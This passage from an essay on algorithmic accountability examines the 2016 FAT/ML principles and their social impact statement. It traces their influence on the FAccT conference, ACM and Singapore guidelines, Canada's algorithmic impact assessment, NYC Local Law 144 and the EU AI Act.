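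Finally, the team would publish error rates by group. For COMPAS in Broward County, these would be the uneven rates that ProPublica found. The statement should also consider sex, gender identity, disability, socio-economic status, education, religion and country of origin, which the outline lists alongside race. The team could calculate the first figures from past cases. Figures from the score's actual use would take more than two years to arrive if the team counted reoffending as ProPublica did. They would also be incomplete, because nobody would know whether the defendants whom judges had kept in jail would have reoffended if released.

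### Fairness without a measure

The illustrative statement would give the public much more information than Northpointe did, but it wouldn't settle whether the score was fair. A score usually can't satisfy both ProPublica's measure of fairness and Northpointe's, and the principles include no rule for choosing between them. Developers who use an algorithm designed with fairness in mind still have to choose, because these algorithms are based on different definitions of fairness. Lum and Johndrow's adjustment, for example, makes predictions independent of race but doesn't preserve test fairness.

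"Principles for Accountable Algorithms" partly addresses this objection. It says that some terms were left "purposefully under-specified" so that the principles would apply broadly, and that builders should interpret them in context. This answer is reasonable, though incomplete. Which error does more harm depends on how a court or agency uses the score, so one fixed measure would suit some uses badly. Diakopoulos had already written that designers make an essential value judgement when they balance the two kinds of error.

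But leaving the term open also leaves that judgement to the builders, who could calculate several measures and then emphasise the most flattering one. A simple remedy would be to make them choose a measure at the design stage, before they see any results, and publish their reasons. Diakopoulos and Friedler's call to publish the criteria comes close to this, but the outline on the website doesn't require it.

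Rohde instead objected that fairness only compares people with one another, so an algorithm could violate everyone's rights equally and still be fair in this sense. She regretted that the principles did not mention human rights, a society's moral values or the rule of law.

Keyes, Hutson and Durbin (2019) made this kind of objection through satire in *A Mulching Proposal*. They cited the principles as one of several standards built on fairness, accountability and transparency, and applied those three values to an imaginary company that grinds up lonely old people for food. An algorithm selects the victims and drones collect them. An audit finds that the system selects 45 percent of white men who are not transgender but far fewer people in most other groups. To correct this unfairness, the engineers add data on 3,000 more people, which brings the rates in all groups to between 41 and 57 percent.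 For accountability, the drone gives each victim ten seconds to object, and for transparency, it lists the variables behind the decision.

The satire is a little unfair to the principles, because they also oblige builders to mitigate "any negative social impacts". No honest statement could make the mulching machine look acceptable. But the outline has no question about whether anyone should build the system at all, and Rohde noted that none of the three sets of guidelines she compared discussed banning systems that failed to meet their requirements.

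The principles are also written only for developers and product managers, although Rohde pointed out that clients, policymakers and public institutions shape these systems too. Paul Zilly's case supports her point, since the judge used COMPAS for a purpose its designer had not intended. A developer could follow all five principles and still have no control over how a judge uses the software. The outline has no item for uses that builders advise against, and such a list would at least have warned the court.

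Her complaint that the document neglects security and data protection is only partly fair, since the Principles for Accountable Algorithms deliberately omit privacy and refer readers to other guidance. But the omission is awkward because the document encourages builders to share training data. A builder who read only the five principles might not notice that sharing data can conflict with protecting privacy.

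### Audits and manipulation

Openness can also help people cheat. The outline includes a question about how builders will allow audits without inviting "unwarranted manipulation", but no method for doing so. In the court example, a defendant who knew that friends' drug use raised the score could deny having such friends. Someone with unlimited access to the interface might also work out much of a secret formula by changing one answer at a time.

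In his earlier article, Diakopoulos argued that companies sometimes exaggerate the danger of gaming. People can't manipulate criteria they have no control over, such as a defendant's past convictions. Some gaming is even desirable. If lenders published their criteria, people might improve their credit scores by handling money responsibly. He recommended asking how someone could exploit each piece of information and who would gain or lose. Builders could also publish results without the design, as carmakers do with crash tests.

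This approach is good for many systems. For the court score, it suggests publishing error rates freely, limiting the number of queries and relying as little as possible on answers that nobody can verify. But defendants would still need to know which of their answers counted against them, so a proper explanation of a score always reveals some of what a dishonest defendant would want to know.

### Who can demand an answer

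No agency checks whether a company has written a statement or whether the statement is true, and a company that ignores the principles faces no penalty. Companies with the most to hide are the least likely to write an honest statement. Diakopoulos had recognised this problem months before the Dagstuhl seminar. He wrote that he did not expect "voluntary compliance with any ethical mandate" where disclosure would seriously damage an organisation's image, and he suggested regulation or routine audits instead.

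In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, Johnson (2022) explains why this is more than a practical gap. She builds on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who described accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. Johnson treats accountability as a social practice that also needs shared norms about what the actor must explain and what counts as a good enough explanation. Because the purpose of accountability is to restrain power, information alone is not enough to achieve it.

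Johnson's example is a collapsed bridge. Investigators might find that a beam failed and ask whether the manufacturer made it badly, the designer chose the wrong size, the builders installed it wrongly or somebody let too much weight onto the bridge. They can answer each question because engineers already have standards for each job. Johnson found few comparable standards for choosing training data or for deciding when a model is accurate enough to use.

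The principles supply some of what Johnson's account requires. Like her, they place responsibility on people rather than on the algorithm. The named contact gives outsiders someone to question, and the statement gives them a promise to hold the builders to. But "interested third parties" are a weak forum, because they can read, test and complain but can't compel an answer or withdraw the system. In the court example, a judge could refuse to use a score that came without a statement, but that power would come from the court rather than from the principles.

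Johnson's account also allows a more hopeful view. When people demand an explanation before everyone agrees that they deserve one, they can help to establish the norm. An organisation that responds, even inadequately, reinforces the idea that it owes a response. Voluntary statements could therefore do some good if enough builders published them and enough outsiders objected to bad ones.

In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 law review article, the legal scholar Sonia Katyal looked for more safeguards inside companies and drew on the principles for her own "human impact statement". She wanted companies to begin with a substantive commitment to fairness, because without one an assessment could become "a mere procedural tool". The statement would also require designers to compare less discriminatory alternatives and explain their choice.

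Katyal also wanted the person responsible for compliance to be separate from the programmers. Diakopoulos and Friedler had accepted someone from the technical team, who would know how to fix the system but might be judging their own work. Even a separate person would work for the company, so Katyal argued for stronger legal protection for whistleblowers as well.

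## What followed from the workshop and its principles?

The workshop grew into an annual conference that accepted 325 papers in 2026. The principles had a smaller effect. Singapore's privacy regulator reused much of their wording in a list that companies did not have to follow, and surveys of AI ethics guidelines include or cite them. But a web search found no organisation that had published a social impact statement in the form the principles proposed. Some governments require algorithmic impact assessments, which are structured accounts of a system's likely effects. Canada's assessment resembles the proposed social impact statement in several ways, though the Canadian government does not name the statement as a source.

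### From workshop to conference

The first FAT* conference took place at New York University on 23 and 24 February 2018. The asterisk, which programmers use to stand for any text, meant that the conference covered more than machine learning. According to its website, the conference built on the success of workshops including FAT/ML and DAT.

Many of the same people ran the 2018 conference. According to FAccT's list of that year's committees, Solon Barocas was general chair, and Sorelle Friedler chaired the programme committee with Christo Wilson, another author of the principles. Joshua Kroll and Suresh Venkatasubramanian also served, so four of the six organisers of FAT/ML 2016 had a role, as did both organisers of DAT and six of the principles' 13 authors. Chouldechova and Albarghouthi chaired tracks, and Kleinberg, Lum and Morgenstern sat on the programme committee.

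FAT/ML had kept its proceedings non-archival, but the new conference published its papers. PMLR's *Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* (2018) contains 17 papers besides the keynotes. Several continued arguments from 2016, including Binns's paper on fairness and political philosophy and a study of feedback loops in predictive policing that Friedler and Venkatasubramanian co-wrote.

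The paper "Gender Shades", by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found that commercial face-analysis software made more mistakes on women and darker-skinned people, and the most on darker-skinned women. Some of the companies responded by improving their software. Benthall recalled in "Critical reflections on FAT* 2018" that some of the audience saw this as a victory, while others found it hard to celebrate better technology for automated surveillance. He thought the conference was full of well-meaning people looking for technical fixes to social and economic problems, and noted that few papers criticised large technology companies directly. The FAT/ML organisers had raised a similar worry in their 2016 call for papers.

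The conference was later renamed ACM FAccT. ACM is the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists. dblp's bibliography page, *ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency (FAccT)*, lists the earlier and later names as one series. The 2025 conference in Athens received 812 full papers and accepted 218, and the organisers expected more than 500 people to attend, according to FAccT (2025). FAccT (2026) reported 985 submissions and 325 acceptances for the next meeting in Montreal, where FAT/ML had started. More than a third of those accepted papers were mainly about evaluation, while only 30 were mainly about law and policy.

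### Where the principles went

On 12 January 2017, seven weeks after the principles appeared on the FAT/ML website, the ACM US Public Policy Council issued its *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability*. The statement lists seven principles: awareness, access and redress, accountability, explanation, data provenance, auditability, and validation and testing. These clearly overlap with the FAT/ML principles, but the statement doesn't cite them, and its only footnote is to a Federal Trade Commission report on big data. The two groups may have drawn on ideas that were common at the time.

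The ACM list is stronger in one respect. It holds institutions responsible for decisions made by the algorithms they use, even if they can't explain in detail how the algorithms work. Unlike the FAT/ML principles, it would therefore cover a court that misused a score.

The ACM list is weaker on openness than the FAT/ML principles. The ACM council used "auditability" to mean keeping records so that suspected harm could be investigated. Under the FAT/ML principles, interested outsiders should be able to probe a system even if they don't suspect harm. The ACM list also has no equivalent of the social impact statement. ACM's European council endorsed the seven principles in May 2017, according to ACM SIGAI's *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017). In October 2022, ACM's *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems* (2022) went further and called for impact assessments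 before deployment.

Singapore provides much better evidence of influence. In 2020, its Personal Data Protection Commission published a guide for companies, the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, with an annex of ethical principles "distilled from various sources". A footnote lists the FAT/ML principles as one source. The entry on accuracy repeats the FAT/ML text almost word for word, and the entries on explainability, fairness and redress are close to it. The commission made a small improvement by specifying that avenues of redress should be "impartial".

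But the annex leaves out some of the most practical parts. Its entry on auditability copies the FAT/ML sentence but omits the requirement for detailed documentation, suitable APIs and terms of use that permit testing. It also omits the social impact statement. A second annex describes audits in general cautiously, as something a regulator might request during an investigation or a supplier might arrange for a customer. This is much narrower than letting any interested researcher test a system. The commission told companies only that they "may consider" adopting the principles.

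The legal scholar Katyal's proposal for a human impact statement is another documented case, though it is not a rule. The other evidence is mostly citations. *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 survey of guidelines, includes both the FAT/ML and the ACM lists. Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) cites the FAT/ML principles.

These surveys show that the subjects of the principles became common, but not that the principles caused this. According to *The fragmentation of responsible AI*, an overview of such surveys, Hagendorff found that privacy and fairness tied as the most frequent issues in 22 guidelines, followed by accountability. Corrêa and colleagues later found that transparency, explainability and auditability, counted together as one theme, were the most frequent in 200 guidelines. Almost any list written in these years would have shared several headings with the FAT/ML one.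 The FAT/ML authors had deliberately left out privacy, one of the two most frequent issues in Hagendorff's count.

The social impact statement was the most distinctive part of the 2016 document, and *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* praised its questions because similar lists lacked them. Some companies may have used the questions privately, but the statement was meant to be public, so the absence of published examples is disappointing. The OECD's catalogue includes the *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms* but has no use cases for it. Nor is its inclusion a sign of approval, since the OECD neither vets nor endorses the tools it lists.

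### Canada's compulsory assessment

Canada's federal government has required algorithmic impact assessments since April 2019, when its Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect. The directive covers systems that make administrative decisions, such as those on work permits, or help officials make them. It does not cover private companies' own decisions.

A department fills in a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about what it is doing to reduce the risk. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the official description, gives the number of points for each area:

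| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The project's risk points, as a percentage of 169, put it on one of four levels, from "little to no impact" to "very high impact". Higher levels have stricter requirements, including for outside review of the system and human involvement in its decisions. If a department gets at least 80 percent of the mitigation points, it can deduct 15 percent from its risk score.

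Suppose a project has 95 risk points, or 56 percent, which puts it on Level III. With 61 mitigation points, just under 80 percent, it stays there. With 62, its risk score falls to about 81 points, or 48 percent, which puts it on Level II. One more point for, say, better consultation can therefore reduce the safeguards that the department has to apply. Any system of levels has awkward cases at the boundaries, but in this one the department scores its own project.

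Under an odder rule in the instructions, a department that does not know the answer to a question must select the lowest-scoring option. This is sensible for questions about mitigation, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But for questions about risk, ignorance makes the system look safer. Choosing the highest score for unknown risks would be more cautious and would give departments a reason to find out.

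The timetable is very close to the one proposed in 2016. Departments complete the assessment when design begins and again before the system goes into use, when they publish the final version. They then review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Treasury Board says it developed the tool from "best practices" and consultations. It doesn't mention FAT/ML, so the similarity is not evidence of influence.

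Canada made several of the 2016 demands binding and left others out:

| Demand in 2016 | Canada's federal rules |
|---|---|
| Responsibility | The assessment names the senior official in charge of the programme. Departments must offer a way to challenge decisions. |
| Explainability | The questionnaire covers the system's ability to explain its outputs and the reasons it produces for decisions. |
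| Accuracy | Departments must test the system and monitor outcomes. |
| Auditability | Some systems need peer review. The Treasury Board oversees compliance. |
| Fairness | Departments must analyse effects by gender and other characteristics. |
| Publication | Departments must publish the assessment before the system goes into use and keep it up to date. |

The largest omission is open testing. The tool gives outside researchers no interface for submitting invented cases, so they can read what a department reports but can't easily check it. The Treasury Board's description also doesn't include the hand-checked sample of data with a published error rate that the FAT/ML principles recommend. Neither the principles nor the Canadian government specifies a single measure of fairness.

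Compliance is hard to measure. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* reported only 18 published assessments in 2024, five years after the directive took effect. Kaye (2024), in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, counted 22 in August, nearly half of them from the immigration department. The government published its first register of AI systems in November 2025. It lists more than 400 systems in 42 institutions, according to *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025).

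The compliance rate can't be calculated from these figures, which are more than a year apart. The register also covers AI in general, while the directive covers only systems involved in administrative decisions, so many of the 400 may have needed no assessment. Still, 22 is a small number for a whole federal government, and the register should make it easier to ask departments why a particular system has no assessment.

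Benoit Deshaies, who helps oversee the assessments at the Treasury Board, told Kaye that their quality had improved over five years but still varied. IT departments had often written the early ones without people who understood law or human rights. Departments do not have to work with his team, though he thought the results were better when they did. The Government of Canada's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* describes a later proposal to have an assistant deputy minister approve each assessment before publication. This would make it harder for a senior official to claim ignorance of a system's risks, but the approval would still come from inside the department.

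### Other laws in New York and Europe

New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers automated tools for hiring and promotion, since July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Employers must also tell candidates about the tool. The audit compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, much like the "80% rule" that the FAT/ML organisers wanted to get beyond, but the law sets no minimum rate.

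The law therefore requires an outside auditor to carry out one form of the fairness check, which is more than Canada requires, but it leaves out most of the rest. Rejected candidates have no right to an explanation or an appeal, and the audit does not have to include false positive and false negative rates, which were central to the COMPAS dispute.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires public bodies, private providers of public services and certain users of AI in credit and insurance to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system that the Act classes as high-risk. They must identify who could be harmed and how, how people will oversee the system and how complaints will be handled. They must then notify a regulator of the results.

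This places responsibility on the organisation that uses a system, which the FAT/ML principles did not do, and it partly answers Rohde's complaint that they ignored human rights. But it gives the public no general right to test the system. It also has no record of compliance to judge. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

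### Which harms get counted

A department or company can complete every part of an assessment and still miss what matters most to the people affected. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues explain this in a 2021 FAccT paper, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, by distinguishing impacts from harms. Impacts are measures that institutions have agreed to use in place of harms, which are things that happen to people. For example, an environmental assessment might estimate how much a project will pollute a river, when the underlying concern is that people could fall ill.

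The substitution is often necessary, because an official can't act on every individual experience. But whoever chooses the measures also decides which harms count. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability*, a longer report from the same research group, gives the example of a hiring program. A difference in its error rates for men and women is an impact, and unfair exclusion from a job is the harm. A company could equalise the error rates and still exclude people unfairly in a way it had never measured.

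Their most serious example is an assessment of Facebook's role in Myanmar, which the company commissioned in 2018. The assessors followed established guidelines and listed effects on rights such as security, privacy and freedom of expression. According to Metcalf and colleagues, the assessment left out the refugee crisis that had led people to demand it, and to which critics had accused Facebook of contributing. They also report that the word "genocide" appeared only twice, both times in connection with helpful things Facebook had done or could do. Facebook did remove accounts linked to Myanmar's military, partly because of the assessment.

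Better measurement would solve only part of the problem. *Assembling Accountability* points out that a system can do harm when it works as intended as well as when it fails. A face-recognition program that misidentifies someone can lead to a wrongful arrest, but even one that never makes a mistake can discourage people from attending a protest. An assessment that counts only errors would miss that second harm. The disagreement over "Gender Shades" at the first FAT* conference was about this same issue.

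The critics' other objection is that organisations often judge themselves. Like Johnson, Metcalf and colleagues build on Bovens's idea of a forum with power over the organisation. If a company writes the assessment and decides whether it is good enough, it can gradually reduce the duty to ticking a box to say an assessment took place. Metcalf and colleagues also repeat a Canadian criticism that scored yes-or-no questions were a "particularly shallow form of accountability", because departments did not have to show how their systems worked.

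Some of that criticism is now out of date. In 2023 the Treasury Board added the analysis of effects by gender, age and other characteristics, and it has extended the questions on personal data. The objection to self-assessment still applies, because departments answer the questions and award the points themselves. The Treasury Board oversees compliance, but checking that a form is complete does not establish whether a system should be in use.

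The best reply to the critics is that a public assessment can be useful without being complete. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, designed its 2018 proposal to help affected communities test agencies' claims and decide where, "or if", a system was acceptable. On this view, the agency publishes its list of harms as a first draft, and people who know of other harms can object to their omission.

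Canadian immigration lawyers have used assessments in this way. Will Tao, a lawyer near Vancouver, told Kaye about an assessment of a program that helps sort applications from young people who want to work in Canada. The immigration department had published the assessment together with its analysis by gender and other characteristics. Lawyers had previously asked for such documents in other cases, with little success. Lawyers learnt from the analysis that travel history, requests for medical examinations and country of origin affected how the program categorised applicants. A lawyer who knows this can ask whether country of origin is a fair reason to treat a client's application differently.

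Kaye's account only partly supports the reply. The most useful information came from an attachment whose publication Tao called "unheard of", and the lawyers had to hope that the department would publish more. Kaye also does not report that any applicant won a case because of this information. Watkins, Moss and colleagues wrote in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (2021) that there was too little empirical evidence to say whether algorithmic assessments would work, but they expected wider public access to make an assessment better at holding its makers to account.

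There is firmer evidence that outside scrutiny can change a product. Metcalf and colleagues describe a follow-up to "Gender Shades" in which Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini compared the companies tested in the original study with others that were not. The software from the companies already tested was significantly less biased. The researchers had been able to test those companies' products without an impact assessment or the companies' agreement to an audit, and they published the results with the companies' names.
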